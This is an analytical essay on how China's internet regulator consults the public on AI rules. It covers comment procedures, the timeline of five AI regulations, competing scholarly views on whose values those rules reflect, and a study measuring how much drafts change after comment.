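# Whose Values Shape AI Rules in States with Limited Public Voice

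## What public comment on AI rules means where rulers are not elected

In notice and comment, a regulator publishes a draft rule, accepts written opinions for a fixed period, and then settles the final text. Balla and Xie point out in *The Eagle and the Dragon* that this has been standard procedure for American agencies since the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. China's government uses it too, and since 2021 has sought comments on draft AI rules covering deepfakes, chatbots, AI companions, the labelling of machine-made content, and the algorithms that determine what people see online. Several other governments whose citizens cannot vote them out have also consulted the public on AI laws.

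In a democracy, voters can eventually replace the politicians who oversee an agency that ignores public comments. People in an authoritarian state, meaning here one where they cannot remove their rulers through competitive elections, do not have that option. So it is puzzling that such a government asks for comments at all, and unclear what a citizen gains by submitting one.

Political scientists have suggested several reasons why unelected leaders invite public comment. Balla and Xie, in *Diffusion or Abandonment*, argue that the Chinese Communist Party, which does not face multi-party elections, has staked part of its reputation on meeting citizens' demands for transparent policymaking. Other scholars think consultation helps leaders notice failing policies, bring local officials into line or break a deadlock between ministries. Leaders can seek opinions for any of these reasons without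 giving up control of the outcome, an arrangement usually called consultative authoritarianism.

Who has a say in the rules matters more for AI than for, say, food packaging. China's rules require AI services to uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of national, social and personal values. A chatbot must therefore stay within those values when it answers questions about history, family or religion.

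### Consultation, deliberation and responsiveness

In a public consultation, the government asks for comments, people write in, and the government decides. *Public Consultation and Policy Change in China’s Cyber Governance* (Brussee, 2026), the fullest study of how the Chinese internet regulator handles comments, distinguishes consultation from deliberation and responsiveness. In deliberation, citizens and officials decide together, as when a village meeting settles how to spend a local budget. In responsiveness, the government reacts to opinion it did not solicit, as when officials drop a plan after an online outcry. Consultation and responsiveness can each occur without the other.

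"The public" includes Chinese and foreign companies and civil society organisations as well as citizens. A regulator that changes a draft after public comment may therefore have listened only to a technology firm.

### The making of one rule

The rule on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video, is a good example of this sequence, though the process was unusually fast. The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Until then, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, had never used the term "generative artificial intelligence" in a policy document. It published a draft rule on 11 April 2023, 132 days after ChatGPT's release.

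Outsiders do not see the internal drafting. The CAC has typically finished its own deliberations before it puts a draft online, and some scholars had inferred that the text could not change much after that.

Comments on this draft closed on 10 May. The CAC accepts comments by email and post, and for documents that count as legislation, also through an online portal run by the Ministry of Justice. Several Chinese experts published critical articles about the draft and also sent them to the CAC. The procedure does not let commenters discuss the draft with its drafters, and commenters cannot respond to each other because the CAC does not publish the comments it receives.

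The draft was then revised. Under the general procedure for government rules, a legal affairs office examines the draft and circulates it within the government and to selected outside organisations, experts and citizens. The office may open a second round of public comment, but the CAC usually holds only one.

Other agencies then had to sign. The CAC can make rules only within the remit set by higher authorities. If a subject clearly goes beyond that remit, the CAC must issue the rule jointly with other agencies or work through the State Council, China's cabinet. Generative AI falls within many agencies' remits. According to the Library of Congress' *China*, a note by its law library on the finished measures, six bodies issued them with the CAC: the state planning agency, the broadcasting regulator, and the ministries for education, for science and technology, for industry and information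 technology, and for public security.

The seven agencies issued the rule on 10 July 2023 and it became public on 13 July, 64 days after comments closed. It was much looser than the draft. It took effect on 15 August.

The CAC also meets invited companies and experts behind closed doors. These meetings usually run separately from the comment period, but Brussee cautions that they may continue while it is open. Because the comments are not published, outsiders can rarely tell whether a clause changed because of an emailed comment, a private meeting or an objection from another ministry.

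### What the law requires

Public comment on AI rules in China has a legal basis, though a fairly thin one. The Legislation Law of 2000 established that the Chinese people should "participate in legislation through various channels". In 2001 the State Council issued two sets of procedures to implement this, one for its own regulations and one for the lower-level rules of ministries and local governments. The CAC's AI rules fall under the second set. The State Council revised both sets in late 2017, and since 1 May 2018 they have required drafters to publish most drafts and accept written comments.

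The legal scholar Jamie Horsley describes China's revised rulemaking procedures in *China Implements More Participatory Rulemaking Under Communist Party* (The Regulatory Review, 2018). The comment period must "in general" last at least 30 days, but the procedures don't indicate what would justify a shorter one. Ministries may withhold drafts that must stay secret, and the State Council can decide not to publish its own. The procedures also require a public hearing for controversial ministry-level rules.

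This was still an improvement. *Rulemaking in China*, Barry's article for the US-China Business Council, relays complaints that Horsley had collected about earlier and continuing practice. Many central departments used to allow 10 to 15 days or less for comment on major regulations. Some posted drafts in obscure places or announced them several days after the comment period had begun.

The larger gap is that the 2018 procedures do not require an agency to publish the comments it receives or explain what it did with them. Horsley found the lack of a required explanation particularly disappointing, because the Party and the State Council had both endorsed giving feedback and because drafters, who already have to write an internal explanation of each draft, could have written a public one with little extra work.

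Commenters also have few ways to complain. They cannot challenge a regulation in court, but they can ask the State Council or the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature's top body, to review a rule that conflicts with a higher law. They might be able to sue an agency that skipped a required step, but in 2018 Horsley thought it unclear whether the 30-day period was concrete enough to support such a case.

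The same revision wrote the Communist Party's role into the procedures. Party bodies had long vetted important drafts under conventions and unpublished instructions. Both sets of procedures now include the principle of Party approval and require rules to implement the Party's line, policies and decisions. Horsley thought the aim might be oversight of policy more than interference, but still called the change "a disturbing trend". The change also limits what public comments can achieve. Drafters can use the argument that a draft pursues a Party policy clumsily, but the procedures do not let them accept an objection to the policy itself.

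A further revision, in force since 1 July 2026, explicitly requires drafting to uphold Party leadership, according to the Ministry of Justice's explanation in the *People's Daily* (Zhang, 2026). It also directs drafters to seek the views of citizens, companies, industry associations and chambers of commerce, and creates a fast track for urgent, narrow regulations that cause no major dispute among the parties concerned. The revision applies to the State Council's own regulations, not to ministry-level rules such as the CAC's AI rules.

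### A Party body with a state nameplate

The State Council put the CAC in charge of online content in 2014, and the CAC issues rules and punishes companies as a state agency. But Brussee describes it as functionally a Party institution controlled by the Central Propaganda Department. It has no public inventory of its responsibilities and internal structure.

The CAC seems to benefit from being both a party body and a state regulator. Its party standing gives it political authority over ministries that would otherwise be its equals. When it acts as a regulator, it follows administrative law, including its comment periods, and this lends its rules legitimacy.

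On paper, the CAC consults the public diligently. It has sought comments since at least 2016 and now does so on virtually every new regulatory document. Since 2019 it has also systematically sought comments on a lower class of administrative documents, which generally face looser formal requirements. Balla and Xie describe Chinese regulators as deciding case by case whether to consult the public, but this description no longer fits the CAC.

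But all of this applies only to the CAC's work as a state body. The CAC also issues documents as a Party body, and Brussee found that it had never opened any of those to public comment. It doesn't consult on its general policy documents either. The public can comment on the text of a rule after the CAC, or someone above it, has decided in private that the rule should exist and what it is for.

### The main AI rules and their dates

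Five CAC-led rules make up most of the record on AI. The algorithm rules cover software that recommends posts, videos or goods. The deep synthesis rules cover media generated or altered by AI, including deepfakes. The generative AI rules came third. The labelling rules require marks on AI-made content, and the companion chatbot rules cover human-like services that offer continuing emotional interaction.

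| Rule | Draft published | Comments closed | Final text | Issuing agencies | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm rules | 27 August 2021 | 26 September 2021 | 4 January 2022 | 4 | 1 March 2022 |
| Deep synthesis rules | 28 January 2022 | 28 February 2022 | 11 December 2022 | 3 | 10 January 2023 |
| Generative AI rules | 11 April 2023 | 10 May 2023 | 13 July 2023 | 7 | 15 August 2023 |
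| Content labelling rules | 14 September 2024 | 14 October 2024 | 14 March 2025 | 4 | 1 September 2025 |
| Companion chatbot rules | 27 December 2025 | 25 January 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 5 | 15 July 2026 |

The last row is based on Digital Policy Alert, a database that tracks digital regulation. All five comment periods lasted about 30 days, so the CAC has treated the legal minimum as the norm. Foreign companies have long asked for 60 to 90 days, partly because they have to translate the draft before commenting.

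The time between the close of comments and the final text varies far more, from 64 days for generative AI to more than nine months for deep synthesis. A long gap could mean that officials read the comments carefully or that agencies bargained slowly with each other, but the dates alone don't show which.

### The general AI law that China does not yet have

These rules carry so much weight because China has no general statute on AI above them. Some national laws do bear on AI, including the Cybersecurity Law, which the legislature amended to add provisions on it. But on 4 November 2026 the news outlet Caixin reported in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* that the country still had no unified law devoted to AI.

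Officials spent 2026 promising to move faster on the AI law, but the year started slowly. Changhao's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*, a newsletter on the national legislature, listed the law among the proposals on which the latest committee reports had no meaningful news. In March the Standing Committee committed only to strengthening research on AI legislation, according to China Daily's *Top legislature supports reform, development through quality legislation* (2026).

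Two official plans followed on 11 May. The State Council's plan called for speeding up comprehensive legislation on the "healthy development" of AI. The legislature's plan, the NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026), gave AI lower priority. It listed 15 bills for continued review and 19 for a first reading, but placed AI in a third tier of preparatory projects, which the relevant bodies should research and draft, with review to follow as circumstances allow.

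A spokesman for the state planning agency said on 31 July that the legislative process for an AI law would speed up, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. On 3 November another of the agency's officials promised faster work on a "basic, comprehensive" law. The Standing Committee closed its session three days later. It had adopted laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctica, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Its only AI measure was to ratify an agreement setting up a World AI Cooperation Organization.

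The delay looks at least partly deliberate. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, described the approach in Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026) as rules for particular fields first and a unified law once conditions are ripe. Zhi argued that uses of AI vary so much between industries that a single law could only be vague, and that local experiments and court cases would give the eventual drafters something to work from.

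One such local experiment is under way in Jiangsu, a province on the east coast. In July 2026, its legislature gave a first reading to a regulation promoting the AI industry. Wan (2026) reported in *事关江苏人工智能产业发展，省人大常委会征集意见建议* that the legislature would accept public comments until 31 October by questionnaire, letter, email and website. People in Jiangsu could comment on their province's approach to AI before China had published an official draft of a national AI law.

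A national draft law would let the public comment through the legislature's own channels. The Standing Committee's plan provides for publishing draft laws for comment and for gathering opinion through a network of grassroots contact points. It also calls for a better system of assessing public sentiment before a draft goes out for comment, which suggests that the legislature wants a rough idea of the response in advance. Until there is such a draft, the CAC's comment periods are the public's main formal way to take part in national AI rulemaking.

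How much that opening matters depends on whose input changes the text, whether the text changes the models, and whether the result respects differing values. A draft can change a great deal without any ordinary citizen having influenced it. A duty to uphold certain values has little effect until somebody turns it into tests that a company can run. In China, a standards committee known as TC260 does this. China's AI rules differ from those of other states, but people in China also differ from one another, so a rule could be distinctively Chinese and still fail to reflect the values of many people there.

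## Four answers to the question of whose values count

Scholars and officials disagree about whose values a Chinese rule reflects after public comment. Some scholars think it reflects the rulers' own values and that the comment period is for show. Others think the rulers sincerely want the public's views, because without elections or a free press they know too little about the people they govern. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, traces the AI rules to bargaining among officials, academics, journalists and companies. The Communist Party holds that it represents the Chinese people and that a rule that follows Party policy therefore also follows the people's will.

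Apart from Sheehan, these writers focused mostly on Chinese policymaking in general, so applying their views to AI rules requires some inference.

### Consultation as display

One argument that public comment is for show is that it comes too late. Brussee reports that Jinting Deng and Pinxin Liu, who studied how China drafted its cybersecurity and e-commerce laws, argued that little room for revision remains once a draft is public. They also thought the CAC's high standing made it unlikely that other agencies could push their own priorities into its drafts.

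The value clauses of the AI rules fit this account well. The algorithm rules require companies to "actively transmit positive energy", and the deep synthesis rules require AI-made media to keep to "the correct political direction". The draft on generative AI required content to embody core socialist values, which Sheehan (2023), in *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, treats as boilerplate. Because the drafting procedures rule out objections to Party policy itself, a commenter could usefully ask how a company should comply with such a clause, but not ask for different values.

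Officials also choose the scope, forum, timing and agenda of a consultation, and can exclude subjects they find threatening, as The Diplomat's *The Rise and Fall of Democracy With Chinese Characteristics* (2022) points out. Generous promises of participation have come to little before. Article 9 of the Soviet constitution committed the state to "constant responsiveness to public opinion", but in practice the Soviet party enlisted citizens to carry out policy and kept them out of making it. *Retrofitting Communism* (Gueorguiev 2014), a dissertation on public consultation in China, recounts this history and cites the legal scholar Wang Xixin, who sees Chinese participation as similar "window-dressing" meant to distract from democratic reform.

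The usual explanation for why governments consult the public is that people accept a decision more readily if someone has asked for their opinion. This can work even if the text stays the same. In an experiment that the political scientist Rory Truex reported in *Consultative Authoritarianism and Its Limits* (2017), people who were shown the national legislature's online comment portals became more satisfied with the regime, but only if they were less educated and politically excluded.

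Gueorguiev's main objection to the display view is that the government and commenters would be foolish to persist with consultation if it had no effect. The government spends resources on it, and hundreds of thousands of citizens send in comments and criticisms. The gain in acceptance could explain why the government continues. It is harder to explain why citizens keep commenting, though some might do so because a small chance of being heard is better than none.

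Defenders of the display view can also retreat to the weaker claim that comments may alter details but never principles. This is much easier to defend, and it is close to their opponents' view, since those opponents accept that the Party decides which questions are open.

### Consultation as a source of information

John Stuart Mill called the belief that a good despot would be the best ruler a "radical and most pernicious misconception". Gueorguiev takes from Mill the practical point that a despot would have to be all-seeing as well as good. Even a ruler who wanted to serve the people would need to know what they wanted and what was going wrong.

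Authoritarian rulers have difficulty learning what their citizens think. They restrict elections, the press and political debate, through which governments usually learn that a policy is unpopular. The local officials they depend on for news have reasons to present failures as successes. Citizens who are afraid may state views in public that differ from those they hold in private, which is called preference falsification. Gueorguiev cites the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous industrial and farming campaign, as an example of what such ignorance can lead to.

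Public comment should therefore be more useful to an autocrat than to an elected government, which already has other sources of information. The drawbacks should be smaller too. Critics of public participation in democracies complain that it duplicates the work of elected legislatures and weakens them, but this is a minor concern where the legislature is already weak.

Gueorguiev illustrates the argument with two local policies. In Zhoukou, a city in Henan province, officials set out to turn 3.5 million burial plots into farmland without consulting anyone. They had more than two million graves dug up within weeks. After a public outcry they dropped the policy, and over a million graves went back to their original sites. Beijing's officials were more careful in 2008, when they wanted to keep half of the city's private cars off the road each day during the Olympics. They commissioned polls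 and allowed a public debate. When the polls showed that drivers were unhappy, the city announced tax rebates and publicised that government cars would face restrictions too. Opinion shifted as the air and traffic improved, and the city brought the restrictions back soon after they expired. Two cases cannot show that consultation caused the different outcomes, and a driving ban is easier to reverse than an exhumation. But they do show why a government might want to know public opinion before it acts.

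Gueorguiev also predicts when autocrats will consult, by adapting Victor Vroom and Arthur Jago's management model of when bosses involve their staff in decisions. An autocrat should consult when a policy needs people's cooperation, when opposition is likely, and when speed is not essential. Governments in any country close intelligence and anti-terrorism to consultation because they don't want to disclose their plans, and autocracies also close political organisation, internal security and media censorship for this reason. People may comment on policies but not on politicians. China experimented with elections and stronger legislatures in the 1980s and 1990s, and Gueorguiev argues that the Party pulled back once voters and legislators began to nominate their own candidates for important posts.

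AI rules fall on both sides of this line. Governments have a reason to consult companies about a chatbot rule because it depends on their cooperation, but the rule is also an instrument of censorship, which is a reason not to consult them. On this view, one would expect comments to affect a document's clauses on training data, filing and liability far more than its clauses on political content.

Baogang He and Mark Warren, two political theorists, go further and argue that Chinese officials sometimes let themselves be persuaded. *Authoritarian Deliberation* (He and Warren, 2011) named this combination of concentrated power and persuasion, and *Authoritarian Deliberation in China* (2017) updated the argument. They distinguish democracy from deliberation, though the two usually go together. Democracy gives people power over decisions that affect them, through votes and rights. Deliberation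 is communication that changes minds through reasons, without threats or payments. A ruler can therefore allow deliberation while keeping the decision.

He and Warren suggest five reasons for doing so:

- It draws dissent into places that the Party controls.
- It produces information that helps officials avoid mistakes.
- It gives businesses, whose taxes many local governments depend on, somewhere to bargain.
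- It protects officials against suspicions of corruption, since they can point to an open process.
- It spreads the blame for painful decisions, because "we decide" makes citizens responsible too.

Only the second strictly concerns information. The first and the last would serve even a government that did not intend to change anything, so He and Warren's account differs less from the display view than it first appears.

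He and Warren's best examples are local. In the city of Haining, people with a grievance against the government can choose a jury from a pool of one hundred, forty of them ordinary citizens, and the jurors vote on whether the complaint is legitimate. He and Warren acknowledge that political elites choose the topics, and that such forums are more often local than national and mostly deal with municipal and economic questions. They expect deliberation to strengthen authoritarian rule in the short term. In the long term, they think it could lead to democracy, as people come to expect a say and officials resort to votes when discussion doesn't produce agreement, but they know of no country where this has happened.

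Emailing the CAC probably does not count as deliberation, even on He and Warren's broad definition. An official might find a comment persuasive, but commenters get no reasons in return. The closed-door meetings with companies and experts are more likely to qualify.

*Listening and Learning*, Jessica Teets's study of how the Chinese government took advice on its charity law, compares four ways of influencing a draft. Invited consultations with officials carry the most weight but are also the most exclusive, since officials choose whom to invite. Public comments carry less weight and are exclusive too, since only officials read them. Conference reports and media campaigns let people discuss a draft with each other and reach positions that none of them held at the start. Teets argues that Xi Jinping's government has favoured the exclusive channels and so hears mainly from elites, in particular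 "loyal experts". If so, it is not solving its information problem very well.

One could reply that the government doesn't need to know everything, because it can learn whether an AI rule is workable from the companies that must comply and from invited experts. But the information it collects this way is about feasibility and resistance, so citizens' values matter mainly as possible obstacles to a policy. The government could easily miss a value that people hold without causing trouble over it.

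### Rules as the outcome of bargaining

Sheehan thinks it is a mistake, in the case of AI, to treat "the government" as a single actor with goals of its own, as both of these accounts do. He traced the terms and requirements in the finished rules back through state media, academic work and company publications to find out who had first proposed them. He concluded in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024) that the rules came from mid-level officials, academics, technologists, journalists and policy researchers at technology companies, rather than from top-down edicts.

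Sheehan describes the process as a "policy funnel" with four layers.

**Real-world roots** are the changes that create a demand for policy, such as a new technology or business model, and the economic and political conditions that limit what regulators can do. ChatGPT created the demand for China's generative AI rules. The country's position in the AI race and its growth prospects affected how strict those rules could be.

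**Xi Jinping and Party ideology** determine what counts as a problem and how officials understand it. Xi said in a 2018 speech that AI must be "safe, reliable, and controllable", which gave officials a goal and left them to work out the details. Sheehan contrasts this with issues Xi has managed closely, such as the crackdown on private tutoring and the cancelled stock market listing of the financial company Ant Group. State media have not described Xi as directing the AI rules, and the rules lack the uncompromising approach Sheehan associates with Xi's interventions.

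In the **world of ideas**, think tank scholars, AI scientists, investigative journalists and corporate lobbyists argue over the problem and possible solutions. One influential participant is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry that has worked closely with the CAC. Sheehan found the debate on AI unusually open, while there is almost no room for debate on a subject like Taiwan. He suggests the AI debate is open because the subject is technical and new, and because ministries and state companies have not spent decades defending their positions on it.

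**The Party and state bureaucracies.** Ministries compete to have their policies adopted, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has been the most successful on AI so far. It puts its issues on the agenda of the Party's Central Committee, drafts the rules with help from experts at other ministries' think tanks, and then recruits other agencies to co-sign. Co-signing gives those agencies a stake in the rule and helps with enforcement. The science ministry, for example, did not sign the algorithm and deep synthesis rules but signed the generative AI rules, which cover more of how developers train models.

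Sheehan says proposals "pinball" back and forth between the layers, and that most of the activity on AI has been in the last two.

If this is right, the question of whose values an AI rule carries has more than one answer. Sheehan identifies several goals behind the rules. The overriding one is to make the technology serve the Party's agenda, especially its control of information. But the people who shape the rules also want to deal with AI's effects on society and help China lead the world in AI, and these goals can conflict. The same rule can contain a clause protecting delivery workers from punishing schedules and a clause on positive energy because different people added them for different reasons.

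The obvious difficulty is the second layer, since Sheehan accepts that few participants will go against the Party's ideology and that no decision will contradict Xi's expressed wishes. Someone who holds the display view could say this concedes the main point, because people may bargain only over matters the leadership doesn't care about, and the leadership decides which those are. Xi's absence from the details might also mean only that officials correctly guessed what he wanted. Sheehan replies that these limits still leave substantial room, and that much of AI's effect on people's lives falls within it. This seems fair for work and pricing, but less so for what a chatbot may tell people about history or religion.

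Finding a phrase in an academic article before it appears in a rule also does not show that the article caused the rule. Regulators commissioned some of this research themselves and may have wanted arguments for what they already intended to do. The model is also better at explaining rules than at forecasting them. In 2023 Sheehan thought a draft of a national AI law could appear later that year or in 2024, but there was still no such law in November 2026.

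### The Party as the people's representative

The official Chinese view is that the country is already a democracy. In a December 2021 white paper, *China: Democracy That Works*, the State Council described a "whole-process people's democracy" made up of elections, consultation, decision-making, management and oversight. It does not treat elections as the most important part. It says that the right to vote matters but the right to "participate extensively" matters more, and that what politicians deliver matters more than what they promise. It also says that people who are "awakened only to cast a vote but become dormant afterwards" do not live in a true democracy.

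Chinese citizens directly elect the members of people's congresses in townships and counties, and each congress above that level is chosen by the one below. The State Council says openly that this system lets the Communist Party make the candidates it recommends state leaders. The eight other legal parties all accept the Party's leadership. The State Council's white paper calls that leadership the "fundamental guarantee" of democracy because, it argues, a country of 1.4 billion people needs a strong central authority to represent them all. It also argues that competing parties would act for the classes, regions and groups behind them and divide society.

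The link between the Party and the people is supposed to be the "mass line", a principle from Mao's time that the State Council summarises as "from the people, to the people". Officials gather people's views, turn them into policy, and take the policy back to the people. Public comment on draft rules fits easily into this process. The white paper's showcase example is the five-year plan that began in 2021. The drafters condensed about a million online messages into just over 1,000 suggestions, "accepted all pertinent suggestions", and made 366 changes to the draft. The numbers are impressive, but how much influence the public had depends on who decided which suggestions were pertinent.

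Under this doctrine, the Party has formed core socialist values out of the people's values, so the two do not conflict. An AI rule that upholds core socialist values would therefore carry out the people's will.

The main objection is that nothing could ever show that the Party had misjudged the people's will. Rongxin Li's *Consulter sans débattre en Chine* (2026), based on research in China between 2022 and 2025, describes the Chinese system as responsiveness without accountability. Li rejects the idea that consultation there is a façade. People who call the national 12345 hotline often get their drains fixed and their pension disputes resolved. Li proposes judging a consultation on five points: how easily people can take part, how independent the process is of the state, whether what people say reaches those who decide, whether it binds them, and whether officials who ignore it face any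 consequences. The Chinese system does well on the first and badly on the last two. Li calls the result "guided voice", in which people have more opportunities to speak but less choice.

Li gives the example of a resident who complains that a factory has been poisoning the water for three years and no official has reacted. Software that sorts complaints may file this as an environmental issue of medium urgency and send it to the responsible office, which may even deal with the factory. But the complaint also accused the officials, and that accusation is lost even though nobody censored it. Li thinks that people gradually learn to express only grievances the system can process, though he concedes that the evidence is indirect. Something similar could happen if a citizen commenting on an AI rule objects that the state should not decide what a chatbot says about religion, and an official files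 the comment under "content standards, wording".

In partial reply, the State Council says that China checks the abuse of power through oversight by congresses, supervisory commissions, courts, auditors, the media and the public, and that replacing one ruling party with another would not do this any better. It adds that a country's own people should judge whether it is democratic, not "a handful of outsiders". This last point is reasonable, but it counts against the doctrine as much as for it. The people need some way to express an unfavourable judgement, and the bodies that the State Council lists all operate under the leadership of the party being judged.

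### Political meritocracy

Another philosophical argument for unelected government, which does not rely on the mass line, is that those most able to govern well should govern. In *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, Fung and Etienne (2021) apply this argument to AI by comparing Chinese and European ethical principles. They trace the Chinese approach to a Confucian tradition of "rule for the people" rather than "rule by the people". In that tradition, leaders earn authority through competence and virtue. On their reading, European principles protect individuals from specific harms, including harms by the state, whereas Chinese principles guide developers towards the good of society. They compare the state's access to personal data to that of parents who look at their children's information to guide and protect them.

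Two philosophers have made the general case in more detail. Daniel A. Bell argues in *The China Model* (2015) that voters are often poorly informed and that elections neglect people who cannot vote but will live with the results, such as future generations and foreigners. Bell's ideal is democracy in local government and selection by ability and virtue at the top, with room for experiments in between. Tongdong Bai's *Against Political Equality* (2019) draws on the Confucian thinker Mencius. Bai agrees that a government is legitimate only if it serves the people, but doubts that most people have the time or knowledge to judge complicated policies. Bai proposes a legislature with one chamber elected by citizens and another made up of people chosen for their competence and moral character.

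Neither of these is a defence of the Chinese government as it stands. Bell acknowledges a wide gap between the ideal and Chinese practice, and Bai's elected chamber has no counterpart in China's national legislature. It is also unclear whether the Party selects for merit in the relevant sense. The State Council says its system for appointing officials keeps power with "those loyal to Marxism, the Party, and the people". Loyalty to the Party is different from competence, and the two could conflict in a dispute over Party policy.

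Mill's objection applies here too, since able rulers still need to know what is going on. Consultation might partly meet it, and a meritocrat can accept Gueorguiev's argument by having the able decide and the public inform them. A harder problem is that AI rules are partly about values. An engineer may know better than the public how to test a chatbot without knowing better what it should say to someone who is losing their faith. Confucians can reply that people also cultivate moral judgement, and that some become better at it than others. Whether someone finds the case for meritocracy persuasive probably depends on whether they believe this, and whether they think an institution could identify people with better moral judgement without simply promoting those who agree with it.

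### Where the answers part

The four views lead to different expectations about AI rules. The expectations about how rules affect models are the most speculative, because most of these arguments were not written with AI models in mind.

| | Display | Information | Bargaining | Representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does comment change the text? | Rarely, and never on principles | Yes, where it reveals errors or likely resistance | Yes, where it helps one side in an existing dispute | Yes, where the Party finds a suggestion sound |
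| Whose concerns enter? | The leadership's | Those of people whose cooperation the government needs | Those of groups with expertise, access or publicity | The whole people's, as the Party understands them |
| What would unspoken opinion add? | Objections to the values themselves | Warnings that the government is missing | Little, unless someone influential takes it up | Little, since officials have already gathered it |
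| Do the rules govern models? | Strictly on political content, loosely elsewhere | Where companies can realistically comply | As far as the people who write and apply the tests agree | Yes, since real enforcement is part of democracy |
| Who may speak for the people? | Nobody they are unable to remove | No position | Several groups, each for some of them | The Party or, for meritocrats, the most able |

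A large change between draft and final text, such as the loosening of the generative AI rules, counts against the strong version of the display view. It gives little help in choosing among the other three answers, because the CAC may have learned that its requirements were unworkable, other ministries may have won an argument, or the Party may have listened to the people. Which clauses changed, and who had wanted them changed, is more informative. If only the practical clauses changed, that would fit both the information view and the weaker version of the display view. If the changes match what a particular ministry or industry had been asking for, bargaining is the better explanation. The strongest evidence for the official doctrine would be cases where the CAC adopted a concern of ordinary users that no company or ministry shared.

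The views are also partly compatible. Someone could believe that the leadership fixes the values, that ministries and companies bargain over everything else, and that officials use public comments to find mistakes. The disagreement is then about how much ministries and companies can bargain over.

Drafts and comments cannot settle who may speak for a people. A government could adopt every comment it received without having the people's authority to decide, and an elected government could have that authority even if it ignored every comment. The Party does not accept that competitive elections are the only source of such authority, but it does claim in its doctrine to have gathered the people's views and built its values from them. Evidence could count against this claim, because if it is true, what people think in private should broadly agree with what the rules require.

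## How much Chinese AI rules change after public comment

Although the CAC does not publish the comments it receives, outsiders can compare its drafts with its final texts. Brussee did this for the CAC's regulatory documents from 2014 to the end of 2023. The collection has 49 finished documents and 33 drafts. Eight of the drafts had not yet become rules, which left 25 pairs to compare.

Most earlier research on consultation in China was about whether it makes citizens think better of a policy or of the government. The few studies of drafting each covered a single case, in fields as different as health care and land, so it was hard to say in general what leads officials to change a text. Brussee's documents all come from one agency, the CAC, so differences in budget or office culture between agencies cannot explain the results. One would also expect the CAC to change its drafts very little,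 because scholars have described it as pursuing security single-mindedly.

### Measuring how far a text moved

Brussee used two standard measures of how similar two texts are. Both run from 0, for texts with no words in common, to 1.

Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in at least one. For word sets A and B, it is |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

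Cosine similarity treats each text as a list of word counts and measures the angle between the two lists. It multiplies the two counts for each word, adds up the products, and divides the total by the lengths of both lists. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared counts.

Suppose a draft clause reads "Providers must ensure training data accuracy" and the final clause reads "Providers must take measures improving data accuracy". The draft has six distinct words and the final version has seven. They share four ("providers", "must", "data" and "accuracy") out of nine distinct words in total, so the Jaccard similarity is 4/9, or 0.44. No word repeats within a clause, so the cosine similarity is 4/(√6 × √7), or 0.62.

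Under the draft clause, a company is responsible for the result, while under the final one it only has to try. A lawyer would call that a major concession, but the scores measure only the change in wording. If the CAC had instead inserted "not" after "must" in the draft clause, the duty would have become a prohibition, yet the Jaccard similarity would have been 0.86 and the cosine similarity 0.93.

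Added length also affects the two measures differently. If a final text keeps all six words of a clause and adds six new ones, its Jaccard similarity to the draft is 0.5 and its cosine similarity is 0.71. Brussee reports both for this reason.

### What the larger changes had in common

Brussee tested four ideas about when a draft changes most. The CAC might change a draft more if it has no strong view on the subject, if the subject is controversial with the public, or if the technology is new. The number of other agencies involved should matter little if the CAC is as dominant as scholars have thought.

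Outsiders cannot observe the CAC's preferences directly, and without the comments they can't tell how controversial a draft was. Brussee therefore sorted the documents by hand into six topics and judged how strongly the CAC was likely to feel about each and how contentious each was likely to be.

| Topic | CAC's likely preference | Likely public contention | Change after comment |
|---|---|---|---|
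| Consumer protection, including personal data | Weak | High | More |
| AI and algorithms | Moderate | High | More |
| Data exports | Moderate | Low | More |
| Cybersecurity and critical infrastructure | Strong | Low | Less |
| Online content | Strong | High | Less |
| The CAC's own procedures | Strong | Low | Less |

The changes line up with the CAC's preferences. On topics where these are weak, the median Jaccard similarity between draft and final text was 0.53, and where they are strong it was 0.78. Cosine similarity gave the same picture. (One subheading in Brussee's article states this result backwards, but the figures are clear.)

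Overall, public contention made no clear difference to how much the rules changed. The rules on online content were among those that changed least, even though people notice when articles and trending topics disappear and are angry about it. The rules on personal data, which are also contentious, changed much more. Brussee suggests that this depends on whom people are angry with, since disputes over personal data are mostly between users and companies, while disputes over censorship are with the state.

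The content rules may also have changed little because China had settled most of its methods for controlling online content before the CAC existed, so even an indifferent regulator might have found little to revise. This is probably not the main reason, because documents that broke new ground should then have changed more than the rest. Brussee classed eight of the 25 as new, including the algorithm, deep synthesis and generative AI rules, and found that they changed about as much as the others.

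Unexpectedly, documents issued by more agencies tended to resemble their drafts less. The correlation between the number of agencies and similarity to the draft was −0.25 for Jaccard similarity and −0.38 for cosine similarity, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Neither is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, which requires a correlation of about 0.40 in either direction with 25 pairs of drafts and final versions. The relationship becomes much stronger without the Cybersecurity Review Measures of 2022, which 13 agencies issued almost unchanged. Brussee has a plausible reason for treating that document as an exception, since it concerns national security, but a reason can be found for most exceptions after the fact.

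A few documents that the CAC drafted and the State Council issued also changed more than the rest. The State Council issues its regulations alone, so a count of issuing agencies would miss the ministries involved behind the scenes. To reflect their involvement, Brussee counted each document as having five co-issuers.

These findings come from a small sample that one researcher coded. Only a handful of the documents cover AI and algorithms, and one of those is about blockchain. Brussee does not claim to have shown what caused the changes, and points out that the factors are hard to separate. A subject on which the CAC is ambivalent is also likely to be one in which several ministries have a stake. Closed-door talks may also account for some of the changes. Even a small change is hard to interpret, because the CAC may have ignored all feedback or may have settled the disputes before it published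 the draft.

Brussee found no sign that comments have mattered more since 2019, when the CAC began to consult the public systematically. Officials must now consult on subjects where they used to avoid doing so, and the CAC has already decided its position on many of these.

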